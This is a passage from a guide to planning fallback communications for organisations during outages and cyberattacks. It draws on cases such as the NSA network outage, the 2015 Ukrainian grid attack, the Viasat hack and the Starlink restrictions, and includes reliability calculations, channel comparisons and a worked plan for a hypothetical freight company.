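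The NSA staggered its employees' arrivals so that tens of thousands of people would not sign in at once. A source said the next day that logging in strained the system more than anything else (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). In its 2020 guidance, the NSA had warned other organisations about separate networks that rely on one authentication server. Nothing public shows whether NSANet had that flaw, but sign-in was evidently what limited its recovery.

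A sign-in service that copes when people log in over an hour or two each morning can be overloaded in an emergency, when everyone logs in at once and retries after failures. Rogers anticipated a similar surge when it restored its mobile network, so it limited how quickly phones could reconnect. For a fallback channel, it helps to record the sign-in service's capacity next to its name. If 600 people have to join an emergency call and the service can admit 20 a minute, the last will wait half an hour.

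The NSA seems to have had another way to reach its staff. Late on the Tuesday night, it sent non-essential personnel a "Code Gray" notification with a new arrival time. People can't read a classified network from home, so the notice presumably went by some other route. The agency also expected backup centres around the country to carry on with intelligence collection, which depends on people there already knowing what to do.

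### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose a plan has three channels, each unavailable in 5 percent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, a risk most organisations would be happy with.

Now suppose that a fifth of each channel's failures come from one cause that disables all three, such as the loss of a common carrier. Each channel fails in 5 percent of emergencies, so this cause occurs in 1 percent of them, and the plan now fails about once in 100 emergencies. The chance of losing all three channels is about 80 times higher than before, but an organisation that tested them separately would see no difference, because each channel is as reliable as it was.

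Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Karl Fleming developed it in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors, which have several copies of important equipment for the same reason that a response plan has several channels. If Q is the chance that one channel fails, β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, and n is the number of channels, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

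βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a common cause disables every channel, and the second is the chance that they all fail independently. In the example, Q is 0.05, β is 0.2 and n is 3, so the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04³, or 0.000064. The common cause contributes more than 99 percent of the total. The formula is slightly simplified, but the error is too small to matter at these values.

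| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| Three channels, no common cause | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three channels, a fifth of failures shared | 1 in 99 |
| Four channels, a fifth of failures shared | 1 in 100 |
| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 196 |
| Two channels that share a fifth of failures, and a separate one that fails 5% of the time | 1 in 1,724 |
| Two channels that share a fifth of failures, and a separate one that fails 20% of the time | 1 in 431 |

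Adding another channel with the same weakness achieves almost nothing, as with the office internet lines that shared a power supply. Replacing one of the three channels with one that doesn't share the weakness makes the plan about 17 times safer, or about four times safer if the new channel fails in one emergency out of five. This is the best argument for tracing dependencies before buying equipment, since an organisation that skips the trace may buy a better version of something it already has.

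β is the weak point of the calculation. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from the records of many similar pumps and valves, but few organisations have had enough communications failures to do the same. The trace doesn't supply a value either, because it shows that two channels share a carrier but not how often the carrier will fail. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value. If only one failure in twenty is shared, the three channels still fail together about once in 384 emergencies, roughly 21 times as often as independent channels would.

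The model also assumes that the common cause always disables every channel. In a real table, email and meetings might share a login while meetings and desk phones share a power supply, so no single failure would disable all three. An organisation in that position can work through each shared item separately, or simply treat the plan as weaker than the figure for independent channels suggests.

The trace can also miss a common cause that is not a component, such as a coordinated attack. In the week of the NSA's trouble, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple also had outages, and a failure in air traffic communications stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Aviation officials traced the air traffic failure to a single router in Arkansas. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that the outages were separate,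 connected with maintenance and technical changes, and not a coordinated attack. Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and called for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that assumption.

Clayton had already attributed the timing to many organisations patching and upgrading old systems in the same period, ABC News reported. Senator Mark Warner added that AI was finding vulnerabilities so fast that companies and agencies felt pressure to fix them immediately, often all at once. If they are right, two suppliers with no equipment in common could still go down in the same week because both were rushing to install patches. An organisation can reduce this risk by asking when its fallback supplier does maintenance and not changing its own main channel then.

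### When someone is trying to break all of them

β describes how often failures coincide by accident, so it is almost meaningless when there is an attacker. Suppose three channels share nothing, and one emergency in ten is an attack by someone who has read the response plan and has a 50% chance of disabling each channel. All three channels fail in one attack out of eight. Across all emergencies, the plan now fails about once in 79, which is more often than in the accidental case with the shared carrier, even though the trace would have found no repeats.

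On 23 December 2015, intruders took control of the systems at three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine, opened the breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and NERC's E-ISAC, 2016) says the attackers also generated thousands of calls to one company's call centre, so that customers reporting outages could not get through. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the disruption to that call centre, at the company serving the Kyiv region, lasted three hours.

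The attackers only had to use up the call centre's capacity, so they could block its telephones without breaking any equipment or finding a component that the telephones shared with the breakers. Attackers can do the same to any number the public can ring, so a response team's conference line should not be a number printed on the website.

The call flood blocked customers' calls, but on its own it would not have stopped engineers from talking to each other. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attackers also scheduled an outage of the battery backup for a telephone exchange that served the companies, and the two measures together seriously degraded the responders' ability to communicate. Both analyses rely on public information rather than the companies' full records, so there are few details about who lost which phone, and for how long.

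The backup battery at that exchange was connected to a network, and anyone who could log in to it could switch it off. A trace would probably have listed the power supply as "mains, with battery backup", and most reviewers would not have looked further. The power row should therefore include who can control the supply. The trace should also record who can control the door locks, the mobile device manager and anything else that can be operated remotely.

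The defenders' own containment made the loss of communications matter more. Operators took their control systems offline, which was sensible while intruders were using them, but they could no longer see the state of the network from the control room. The attackers had also destroyed the firmware in devices that let operators control the breakers remotely. The companies had to send engineers to the substations to operate the breakers by hand, and restored power in about six hours. A utility that plans to fall back on manual operation needs its telephones most when it has taken its control systems offline. It should therefore start its trace from the containment order and check which channels would still work afterward.

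Even so, an attacker who has to disable three unrelated systems needs more skill and time, and may make a mistake that reveals the attack. SANS and E-ISAC estimated that the Ukrainian intruders could have been inside for six months or more before they acted, which would have given them plenty of time to learn about battery units. An organisation can make such preparation harder by keeping the completed trace off its ordinary network, because the trace would show an attacker what to target.

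### Signs that a trace is incomplete

If no item appears twice in the table, the person filling it in probably stopped too early, because nearly every organisation has channels that share a login, a carrier or a small IT team. Entries such as "the internet" or "the cloud" have the same cause. They should instead name a company and, where the supplier will disclose it, a region.

The reviewers should check who helped fill in the table. If only the IT team did, it may be missing the radio in the warehouse and the messaging group that the drivers set up. If nobody from the team that would contain an attack was involved, the final step is probably guesswork. Suppliers should have answered questions too, and if one refused to say where its service runs, the table should show that as a gap.

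Another sign is a trace that covers how people will talk to each other but not how they will make repairs. The engineers at Rogers and Facebook needed routers, logs and management tools at least as much as they needed each other, and a table listing only email and telephones would have missed both companies' worst problems. A plan that sends people to a building has the same gap if nobody has checked how they will get in or who will ring to tell them to go.

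A trace is out of date once the organisation changes a supplier, office or login system. A good record can also mislead. Rogers first rated its network upgrade as high risk, but its method gave credit for earlier success. By the sixth of seven phases, the one that caused the outage, the rating had fallen to low. Five years without a failure may likewise mean that a backup line is reliable, or only that something it depends on has not failed in that time.

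Finally, someone should try to open the trace itself while signed out of the company's systems. The freight company kept its thirty-page plan on the shared drive and would very likely have kept its table of dependencies there too.

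## Choosing fallback channels

Once an organisation knows which of its channels would fail together, it has to find one that wouldn't fail with them. Convenient channels tend to run over networks the organisation already uses, while those that share the least infrastructure with an ordinary office, such as high-frequency radio or a driver with an envelope, are slow or carry very little information.

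Communication accounted for over 60 percent of the recommendations from three successive GridEx exercises in the electricity industry, according to Jesse Sythe's slides in EPRI's *Nationwide Resilient Communications System (NRCS) Kickoff Meeting* (2025). EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a non-profit that does research for utilities.

### Phones and messaging on public networks

In many disasters the telephone network still works but has too many callers, and priority calling helps with this. In the US, CISA runs two priority services for people in government, emergency response and critical industries. With the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS), the caller dials an access number from almost any phone and enters a PIN. With the Wireless Priority Service (WPS), the caller uses an enrolled mobile and dials a short code before the phone number. In both cases,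 the network moves the call up the queue for the next free line.

Priority can't get a call through a network that has failed, so it wouldn't have helped a Rogers customer while the carrier's core was down. It also doesn't help if the person being called has a desk phone on an office network that is down. But it costs little or nothing, and an organisation that qualifies has no good reason not to enrol.

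A messaging service is more useful in a ransomware attack, provided that it is separate from the organisation's usual systems. To keep it separate, the organisation buys phones on a different carrier, registers accounts unconnected to the company login, and keeps the phones out of its device management system. Staff can then text everyone at once, share documents, send photos of a screen or hold a group call.

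The phones still need a mobile signal or wifi, the app supplier's servers, and the cloud that hosts them. They also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a flat battery, a lapsed contract, or an app that won't open until someone updates it.

### Satellite phones and satellite internet

A satellite phone call goes from the handset up to a satellite, down to the operator's ground station, called a gateway, and then into the public telephone network. A storm can destroy every mast around the caller without affecting that path. But a call to an ordinary number still needs the public network at the far end. A call between two handsets on the same satellite system can avoid that network, and on some systems the satellites relay calls to each other, which reduces the dependence on gateways near the callers.

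EPRI assumes that ground stations and commercial carriers would be down in a black sky event, the industry's term for a regional failure of power, telecommunications and other services that lasts much longer than an ordinary outage. Most grid operators' emergency satellite phones are individual handsets, which don't natively support conference calls or connect to the operators' other systems. A handset also needs a view of the sky, so it can't receive calls in a basement.

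The choice of fallback channel also depends on the cause of the emergency. Matt Wakefield of EPRI told EPRI Journal (2018) that the satellite phones most utilities keep could be well suited to natural disasters but would not work during a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground.

Satellite internet carries far more data. A dish connects to the internet through a satellite and a ground station, and the link is fast enough for video meetings and large files. But it replaces only the office's internet line. If ransomware has encrypted the freight company's login server, staff with a satellite connection still can't log in to anything that depends on it.

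### How Viasat's customers lost service

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers shut down tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. Parts of Ukraine's defence staff lost service, according to the trade magazine Via Satellite.

The satellite was undamaged. Viasat later said that the intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and sent the modems commands that overwrote key data in their memory. Via Satellite also mentions disruption to power generation in Germany, where the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 of its wind turbines, though they kept turning.

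Every customer's modem accepted commands from the same management system, so otherwise unrelated customers lost service together. A spare modem that was switched off would probably have kept working, since it could not have received the commands. This is a reason to keep some fallback equipment unplugged, although it will also miss security updates.

### Who can restrict Starlink

After the Viasat attack, Ukraine came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. *How Silicon Valley's Satellites Can Be Targeted* (2025) calls this the first time a nation had based nearly all its military operations on a commercial satellite company's services.

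On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections when they flew fast. Ukraine had received no warning, and one corps saw the link drop for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). Units had to cancel missions. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported that the speed at which the link failed varied from 72 to 161 km/h, and on 15 October it rose to 160 km/h. Officials said the speed caps ended on 24 October, according to *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (Gatopoulos, 2026).

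Accounts conflict over who was responsible. Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit Starshield came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official said the president had never made such a request. Musk said the US government controlled Starshield, but acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled the civilian Starlink service because Ukraine had used it for offensive drone strikes, in breach of its terms. Ukrainian officials denied this.

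*Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) described Ukrainian forces as left without connectivity. But the reported limits applied to terminals in motion, so a dish on the roof of a command post may have worked throughout. Anyone who tested the service from a parked vehicle could have concluded that it was working normally.

Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, gave Militarnyi a plausible explanation for the failure. Ordinary terminals in the area already lost their connection above roughly 70 km/h, a restriction that followed measures to stop Russian forces from using them, but the Ukrainian military had special accounts that were exempt. If he is right, withdrawing the exemption would have been enough to cause the failure, even with every satellite, gateway and terminal working. Lyukov did not rule out a software glitch.

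The trace of a satellite service should therefore record who can restrict the account and on what grounds. Even the contract may not make this clear. Musk said civilian Starlink was for "civilian or defensive use", but *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the published terms as saying it is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry".

The argument resumed in November, when Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, reported significant disruptions to Starshield along more than 700 miles of the front and SpaceX denied changing anything, according to Cook (2026), in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*. The limits seem to have depended partly on location, since Hourani (2026), in *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*, reported that an existing ban on targeting sites inside Russia had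 been partly extended to occupied Ukrainian territory. On 24 November, Zelensky was still complaining of restrictions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026).

Switching to another satellite company is difficult at this scale. Starlink has about 11,000 satellites, while its nearest European rival, Eutelsat, has fewer than 700, according to Axe (2026) in *Europe*. Ukrainian units had some alternatives. One drone battalion told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control. Its members had expected such a day and had systems that did not need Starlink.

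GigaLaw's *Russia Appears to Disrupt Starlink Satellite Internet Service in Ukraine* recounts an earlier failure with a different cause. In May 2024, the service slowed to a crawl for one Ukrainian brigade just before a Russian assault, apparently because of Russian interference. An ordinary company is unlikely to face jamming or White House intervention. It is much more likely to lose satellite service because a payment card has expired or its plan doesn't cover the country it is in. Bernstein reported that space industry security chiefs wanted clear service terms and sovereign control. Most companies can ask for clear terms, but they can't get sovereign control.

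### Radio and couriers

Land mobile radio is the push-to-talk kind that police officers and warehouse staff carry. Two handsets can reach each other over a few kilometres with no other equipment. A repeater on a hill or tall building extends that to tens of kilometres, but adds a site that needs power. Larger systems link their repeaters over cables or microwave, and an organisation should check whether it rents those links from its usual carrier. One person speaks at a time while everyone else on the channel listens, which is slow for conversation but very good for giving the same order to many people.

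High-frequency (HF) radio, at roughly 3 to 30 megahertz, can cross a continent with no infrastructure between the two stations because the signal bounces off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere. If operators aim the signal almost straight up, it comes down within a few hundred kilometres and can reach the far side of a mountain.

The ionosphere changes with the time of day and the sun's activity, so a frequency that works at noon may be useless at midnight, and a solar flare can block contact for an hour or more. Modern radios can test several frequencies and choose one automatically, but operators still need practice.

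In the US, CISA coordinates SHARES, a network in which HF stations run by government bodies and critical industries relay emergency messages for one another. Amateur radio operators also have useful skills and equipment, and many train for disasters. However, US rules restrict them from handling their employer's business outside emergencies. The rules also forbid them to hide the meaning of what they transmit, so a company can ask them to report a warehouse fire but shouldn't expect them to carry its plan for removing a network intruder.

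Couriers depend on roads, fuel and knowing where to go. They are slow for short messages but can move large amounts of data quickly. A driver who takes two hours to deliver a one-terabyte disk averages about 1.1 gigabits a second, which is faster than many office internet connections. The sender should encrypt the disk in case someone steals it, and the recipient should check it for malware before connecting it to a clean system.

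The table compares these options. The costs and times are rough estimates, except for the Starlink price, which is Axe's figure for private users in the US.

| Channel | Range | Capacity | Set-up time | Training | Confidentiality | Cost | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority calling | Wherever the public network works | One call | Seconds, once enrolled | Minutes | Same as any phone call | Little or nothing | Carriers, their power, a PIN or enrolled phone |
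| Separate messaging | Worldwide, with a data connection | Text, files, group calls | Minutes if the phones are charged | Under an hour | High, if the phones and members are genuine | A phone and contract each | Mobile data or wifi, the app supplier, its cloud host |
| Satellite phone | Most of the world, outdoors | One call or short texts | Minutes | About an hour | Moderate | $1,000 or so a handset, plus airtime | Operator, account, usually a gateway |
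| Satellite internet | Where the operator offers service | Video and large files | Under an hour with a dish to hand | A few hours | Depends on the encryption of what runs over it | From $55 a month, plus the dish | Operator, account terms, power, the service at the far end |
| Land mobile radio | A few km, or tens with a repeater | One speaker per channel | Seconds, once built | An hour or two | None without encryption | Hundreds of dollars a radio, much more for repeaters | Batteries, repeaters and their links |
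| HF radio | Hundreds to thousands of km | One speaker, or slow text | Minutes to hours | Weeks, then regular practice | None without encryption | Thousands of dollars a station | Aerial, power, a skilled operator, the ionosphere |
| Courier | A day's travel | Very large, but slow to arrive | Minutes to find a driver | Minutes | High with a trusted courier and an encrypted disk | Wages and fuel | Roads, fuel, an address |

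Buyers are most likely to misjudge the training column. A company can buy an HF radio in a day, but the employee who learned to use it may leave a year later.

### A trial with three power companies

On 25 October 2019, EPRI tried several of these channels with people who would have to restart the grid. Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, means starting a few generators that need no outside power, then using them to start others and reconnect customers in stages. At each step, control rooms must coordinate with each other, with generators and with substations. EPRI wanted to find out whether emergency equipment could provide good enough voice communication to begin a black start.

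The three core sites belonged to PJM, Southern Company and the New York Power Authority, according to Mutualink's *Communications Systems for Black Sky Events* (2020). EPRI wanted private voice links that worked over up to 1,000 miles, let both people talk at once, and needed no additional equipment on the ground between the sites. It chose five commercial products. One used a geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator, and two used satellites in low orbit. The fourth was an HF radio network, and the fifth was Mutualink's own platform, which joins different systems into one call.

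The geostationary link did best. It connected one site to another directly through the satellite, without using the operator's gateways or a commercial carrier, and EPRI found it reliable. A signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel the roughly 72,000 km up and back. This is within EPRI's preferred maximum of half a second, though people will notice the delay.

Mutualink's platform connected the core sites to satellite phones, land mobile radios and ordinary telephone lines. Such bridging becomes more valuable as the number of sites grows. Linking every pair of control rooms separately would take three links for three rooms but 66 for twelve.

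HF radio worked between pairs of sites, but the operators could not use the automatic system for choosing frequencies to set up a three-way connection among the core sites. EPRI attributed this partly to inadequate training on the radio consoles. This is a serious shortcoming because the first stage of EPRI's restoration sequence is an "all-call" that brings control centres together with their regional coordinators. The low-orbit satellite terminals needed a clear view to the horizon in every direction, which many city offices don't have.

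The trial was small and short, and it tested voice. It can't show how the equipment would perform across dozens of sites, or through the weeks without outside power that EPRI wants a permanent system to handle. Nobody had tested the products together in a laboratory beforehand, and EPRI thought doing so would probably have improved the results. The New York Power Authority already used Mutualink's platform, so the trial is weaker evidence of how easily a newcomer could install it. Still, the trial revealed trouble with the radio consoles that a tabletop discussion would have missed.

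EPRI's proposed successor is a national system that would combine satellite links, HF radio and a bridging platform at permanent stations. EPRI estimated that the equipment would cost $400,000 a station, before installation and site improvements. In May 2025 it issued a notice seeking at least eight members to pay $45,000 each for the design phase, a minimum of $360,000 in total. The members would then decide whether to build anything.

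### Simple voice or richer data

One reason to choose simple voice as a fallback is that it needs few components. Every extra component in a data link, such as a router, a login server or a software licence, is something that can fail or that an attacker can use. Malware can travel over a restored data connection, but not through a conversation on an old-fashioned radio. People can also use a telephone when they are tired and frightened.

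Some specialists extend this argument to commercial satellites. EIS Council's *EIS Black Sky Working Groups* argues that the power sector can't rely on any commercial telecommunications in a black sky event and needs its own dedicated system. Voice also suits an organisation with a clear chain of command. Galloway (2018), in *Blackstart/Other Restoration Considerations*, told a US Senate committee that the grid's existing hierarchy would be very effective in a black sky event if its communications were good enough.

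People who want richer links reply that much of the work can't be done by talking. EPRI's slides reproduce an industry list of eleven communication needs for running a damaged grid, and only two are voice calls. The others include measuring the grid's frequency, dispatching generators and monitoring transmission lines. One item is deploying staff as a "human Remote Terminal Unit", which means sending someone to a substation to do what a sensor normally does. That person can report by telephone, but a utility with hundreds of substations would soon run out of people.

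The regulators FERC and NERC (2017) studied how losing control systems would affect grid restoration. Researchers have also built data networks for such an event. One of them, PhoenixSEN, carries voice, text and control data, and Columbia University describes it as a drop-in replacement for the grid's primary networks during a black start. Its developers tested it on realistic grid equipment in exercises led by DARPA, the US military's research agency. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* describes another system from the same exercises, on Plum Island in New York. That system combined sensors and network monitoring so that operators could see the state of the grid without their ordinary communications.

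An organisation without a military research budget can choose between private fibre and a second cloud service. Private fibre has very high capacity and doesn't depend on the carrier. Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians* names fibre as one of Ukraine's alternatives to Starlink. But fibre is expensive to lay, an excavator can cut it, and it may follow the same road or poles as the carrier's cable. A second cloud service takes an afternoon to set up and gives people familiar tools, but it needs a working internet connection, clean computers and accounts that do not use the company login.

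The choice of fallback channel depends largely on the size of the message. A 200-word order is about 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits, so a very slow HF data link at 300 bits a second sends it in 32 seconds. A gigabyte of server logs would take about ten months over the same link. An order to disconnect the warehouses can therefore go by voice or slow text, but investigators who need the logs must have a fast link or a courier.

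An organisation that can afford only one fallback should generally choose the simple one. A team can decide by voice to send someone for the disk, but it can't decide anything together while it waits for a data link to come back. Data matters more if the first hour of the response depends on measurements, as it may for a grid operator. After the 2021 exercise, Brandon Wales of CISA told Utility Dive that it was important to understand "the minimum requirements needed at any given location" to restore power. Each site should know its minimum requirements before it buys anything.

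### How long it takes to dictate an order

Suppose the freight company must give a 200-word order to twelve warehouses by voice. Each recipient writes it down by hand, which limits dictation to about 25 words a minute, so dictation takes eight minutes. Reading it back at 100 words a minute takes two more. If connecting and identifying each other takes one minute and corrections take another, each call lasts 12 minutes. Twelve calls made one after another take 144 minutes, even if everyone answers immediately, so the first warehouse can act more than two hours before the last.

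On a shared radio net, all twelve listen to the same dictation. A roll call at ten seconds each takes two minutes and the dictation takes eight. If every warehouse then repeats the whole order and corrects it, at three minutes each, that adds 36 minutes, for a total of 46. For N recipients, with times in minutes, the two methods take:

- **One at a time:** N × (connection + dictation + repeat-back + corrections)
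- **Shared net:** N × roll call + dictation + N × (repeat-back + corrections)

The shared net is faster mainly because the sender dictates once instead of twelve times. The repeat-backs take up most of the remaining time, and nobody can use the channel for anything else during those 46 minutes. The company could ask one warehouse to repeat the full order and the other eleven to confirm only the action and the deadline, at 20 seconds each. But then an error elsewhere in one of those eleven copies might go unnoticed.

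| Method | Time until the last recipient has confirmed |
|---|---|
| 200 words, one call at a time | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 200 words, shared net, everyone repeats everything | 46 minutes |
| 200 words, shared net, one full repeat and eleven short ones | 17 minutes |
| 40 words, one call at a time | 38 minutes |
| 40 words, shared net, everyone repeats everything | 11 minutes |

The figures for 40 words are based on the assumption that corrections shrink in proportion to the length. Cutting the order to 40 words saves more time than buying the radios, and it costs nothing if someone does it before the emergency. The company could go further and print its likely orders on numbered cards at each warehouse, so that the caller dictates only a card number and a time.

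### A PACE plan for the freight company

In the EPRI slides, the primary channel of a PACE plan is the best and intended one, the alternate is common but not as good, and the contingency is slower or less reliable but can still do the job. The emergency channel is the last resort and may cause delays. These definitions rank channels by how well they work but don't require them to be independent, so four channels that all depend on the same company login would meet the definitions.

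The hypothetical freight company, Pellworth Freight, has a headquarters and twelve warehouses. After its trace, it buys 20 phones on a second carrier and 13 satellite phones, one for each site. Each site has to know when to switch channels, and to which one, without being told, because a warehouse that has lost a channel can't receive instructions on it. Headquarters and the warehouses therefore follow the same timing rules, printed on a card.

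| Step | Channel | When to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Company email and video meetings | Someone suspects that an intruder has an administrator account, or the team is about to disconnect a system these tools need, or two sites have been unable to use them for 10 minutes |
| Alternate | Messaging app on the separate phones | A warehouse that can't connect, or gets no reply within 15 minutes, moves by itself. Everyone moves if more than three warehouses are missing or an unknown member appears in the group |
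| Contingency | Satellite phone, with headquarters calling each warehouse in its own five-minute slot every hour | A warehouse misses two slots in a row |
| Emergency | A driver with a printed order | If no driver arrives within three hours of the second missed slot, the warehouse manager opens a sealed envelope of standing instructions |

The first trigger in the primary row requires only suspicion. If the duty engineer had to prove that an intruder was reading the email, she would probably spend the first hour discussing it on that same email system. Moving to the separate phones by mistake causes a few minutes of inconvenience, so she should be able to order the move without waking her manager.

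A satellite phone stored in a drawer won't ring, so each warehouse has an hourly slot when someone takes its phone into the yard, switches it on and waits. Under the earlier assumptions, an order of up to 72 words fits into a five-minute slot, so that is the practical limit for Pellworth's printed cards. Twelve slots fill the hour, so the last warehouse may wait almost an hour for its instructions. If that is too long, Pellworth needs a second caller with another satellite phone.

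Pellworth left out HF radio because it has no one to operate the equipment and would have to keep thirteen people in practice, though HF would be more independent than a satellite phone. A grid operator with staff in its control room all night might reasonably include it. Pellworth should enrol in priority calling if it qualifies, but this wouldn't count as a fifth channel because it uses the same carriers as the phones.

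The company should run the finished plan through its trace again. The messaging supplier may rent its servers from Supplier M, which also hosts Pellworth's email. The satellite operator may suspend an account that nobody has used for a year. All four steps need someone awake at each warehouse at four in the morning. If a site has no night shift, its card should say whose home the driver goes to.

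## Switching over: reaching people, meeting and checking identity

Pellworth Freight's cards list when each warehouse should move from one channel to the next. Before anyone uses a card, somebody has to decide that the company can no longer rely on its email. The company then has to reach people who may be asleep or driving, bring them into one conversation, and keep outsiders out.

### Who may declare a channel lost

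On 27 June 2017 Adam Banks, who ran security at the shipping company Maersk, was at a photo shoot in Copenhagen when his work and personal phones both rang. Maersk's operations centre in Britain had noticed that some offices weren't starting work on time and others were suddenly logging off. Banks ruled out holidays and unusual weather, decided to shut down the network, and then called the chief executive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The cause was NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data, and it hit companies that did business with Ukraine.

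Banks was right not to wait. The chief executive, Søren Skou, later said he had "no intuitive idea on how to move forward", according to The Register's *NotPetya ransomware attack cost us $300m* (2017). When hackers destroyed much of Sony Pictures' network in November 2014, the studio's chief executive, Michael Lynton, needed more than a day to understand how severe the attack was, CNNMoney (2014) reported. If a plan requires the chief executive's approval, the team may spend its first hours explaining the problem to someone who has never seen one like it.

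Banks was senior enough to act on his own judgement, but Pellworth's duty engineer isn't, so she needs written authority and a promise that nobody will punish her for a reasonable false alarm. The company shouldn't give that authority to everyone. If 40 people could declare email lost and each did so wrongly once in five years, Pellworth would have eight false alarms a year, and the warehouses would probably start to ignore them. It would do better to let anyone report a suspicion and name a few people who can act on it, with at least one always on duty.

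An email outage is obvious, but evidence of eavesdropping is more ambiguous, so the engineer needs a short list of signs that justify switching on their own. Microsoft (2022) describes one in its account of LAPSUS$, an extortion group. After taking over a company's cloud accounts, the group added a rule that sent all incoming and outgoing mail to an account it had created, then removed every other administrator. An unknown name on a security call should also be enough to justify switching, but a slow mail server should not.

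Cancelling the declaration should be harder than making it. An attacker who still controls the email would benefit from sending a false all-clear, so Pellworth could require two named people to give any all-clear together over the fallback channel.

### Spreading the word

Companies normally make staff-wide announcements by email, and some do so even when they suspect that someone is reading it. In spring 2025, hackers tried to get into the systems of the Co-op, a British supermarket, insurance and funeral company. BBC's *Co-op cyber attack* reported that an internal email told the company's 70,000 staff to keep their cameras on in remote meetings, verify everyone attending, and not record or transcribe calls. Computer Weekly's *Co-op instructs staff to be wary of lurking hackers* reported that the company also warned staff by email that intruders might be monitoring its communications, in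 which case the intruders could read the warning too.

There was some sense in this, since few other channels reach 70,000 people quickly. An intruder would also learn very little from general advice about cameras, and far more from a link to a new emergency meeting. A switch notice should therefore contain no new number, link or address, only an instruction to use the card that staff already have. This also limits the harm from a forged notice, since the forger can only move people onto the company's own fallback.

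Sony couldn't send email. On the Monday of the attack, some staff learned from a security guard, a colleague or a handwritten sign that they shouldn't turn on their computers, according to *Inside the Sony Hack* (Hess, 2015). Later instructions arrived fourth-hand. People passed on the instruction to unplug computers without knowing whether it meant the network cable or the power cord, so staff unplugged everything. Pulling the network cable isolates a computer, but cutting the power also clears its working memory, which investigators may want to examine.

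Still, a guard at the gate is quite a good channel, because the guard meets everyone who comes in and a remote attacker can't alter a paper notice. Pellworth could print notices in advance with the exact wording, leaving blanks for the time and the name of the person giving the order.

### Directories and standing instructions

Sony lost its telephone directory along with everything else, and staff could ring a colleague only if they could work out the number. At Maersk, Banks sent his assistant to write phone numbers on a sheet of A4 paper. An organisation can prepare such a list before an attack, arranged by role, with two numbers on different carriers for each person.

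It then has to keep the list accurate. If a fifth of the entries change in a year, an annual directory has about one wrong entry in ten on average, and one in five just before the next printing. Printing it every three months cuts the average to one in forty. Daily Energy Insider reported that the 2023 GridEx exercise showed industry executives had no common list of satellite phone numbers, and that the recommendation was to evaluate platforms, processes and costs for developing and maintaining one. Maintenance is the part that needs a permanent owner. Manny Cancel, who led the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, told reporters that the exercise's recommendations "require resources, they require funding".

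A complete directory would also be very useful to an impostor. Most staff need only a wallet card with four or five numbers, and each site can keep the full directory in a sealed envelope.

Standing instructions cover people nobody can reach. Pellworth's instructions might be that a warehouse manager who can't sign in and has heard nothing for 30 minutes should leave the computers off, load lorries from paper and take the satellite phone into the yard for the next hourly call. Silence alone is poor evidence, since it may mean that all is well or that headquarters has the wrong number. A missed call at a fixed time is much better evidence, which is one reason for scheduling calls every hour.

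An attacker who can cut off communications can also deliberately trigger these instructions, so they should contain only actions the company could tolerate on an ordinary day. Pellworth could get through a slow morning of paper loading, but it might not survive if twelve managers wiped their servers because a phone network was down.

### A phone tree for 155 people

In a phone tree, each person who gets a message passes it to several others. Suppose the duty engineer calls five people, each of them calls five more, and each of those calls another five. The message reaches 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 people. At three minutes a call, each round takes 15 minutes and the whole tree takes about 45. One person making all 155 calls would need 7 hours 45 minutes.

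Now suppose each call succeeds 80% of the time and nobody makes the calls that a missed person would have made. On average, the engineer reaches four of the first five people, those four reach 16, and those 16 reach 64, for a total of 84. The other 71 hear nothing, although most of them would have answered if someone had called. Missing one person in the first round means that person and the 30 people below them are not told.

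The simplest remedy is for the caller to make the calls assigned to anyone who doesn't answer. This needn't slow the tree, because the engineer has finished her own calls by the time the missing person would have started theirs. She falls behind only if two or more people in a round fail to answer. A second number for each person also helps. If each number works 80% of the time, independently of the other, a caller reaches 96% of people.

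| Arrangement | People reached, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| One number each, nobody covers the gaps | 84 |
| One number each, callers take over missing people's lists | 124 |
| Two numbers each, nobody covers the gaps | 138 |
| Two numbers each, callers take over missing people's lists | 149 |

The figures for two phone numbers are optimistic, because someone who sleeps through one phone may well sleep through the other. Each caller should report back up the tree, because otherwise the engineer can't tell whether she has reached 84 people or 149.

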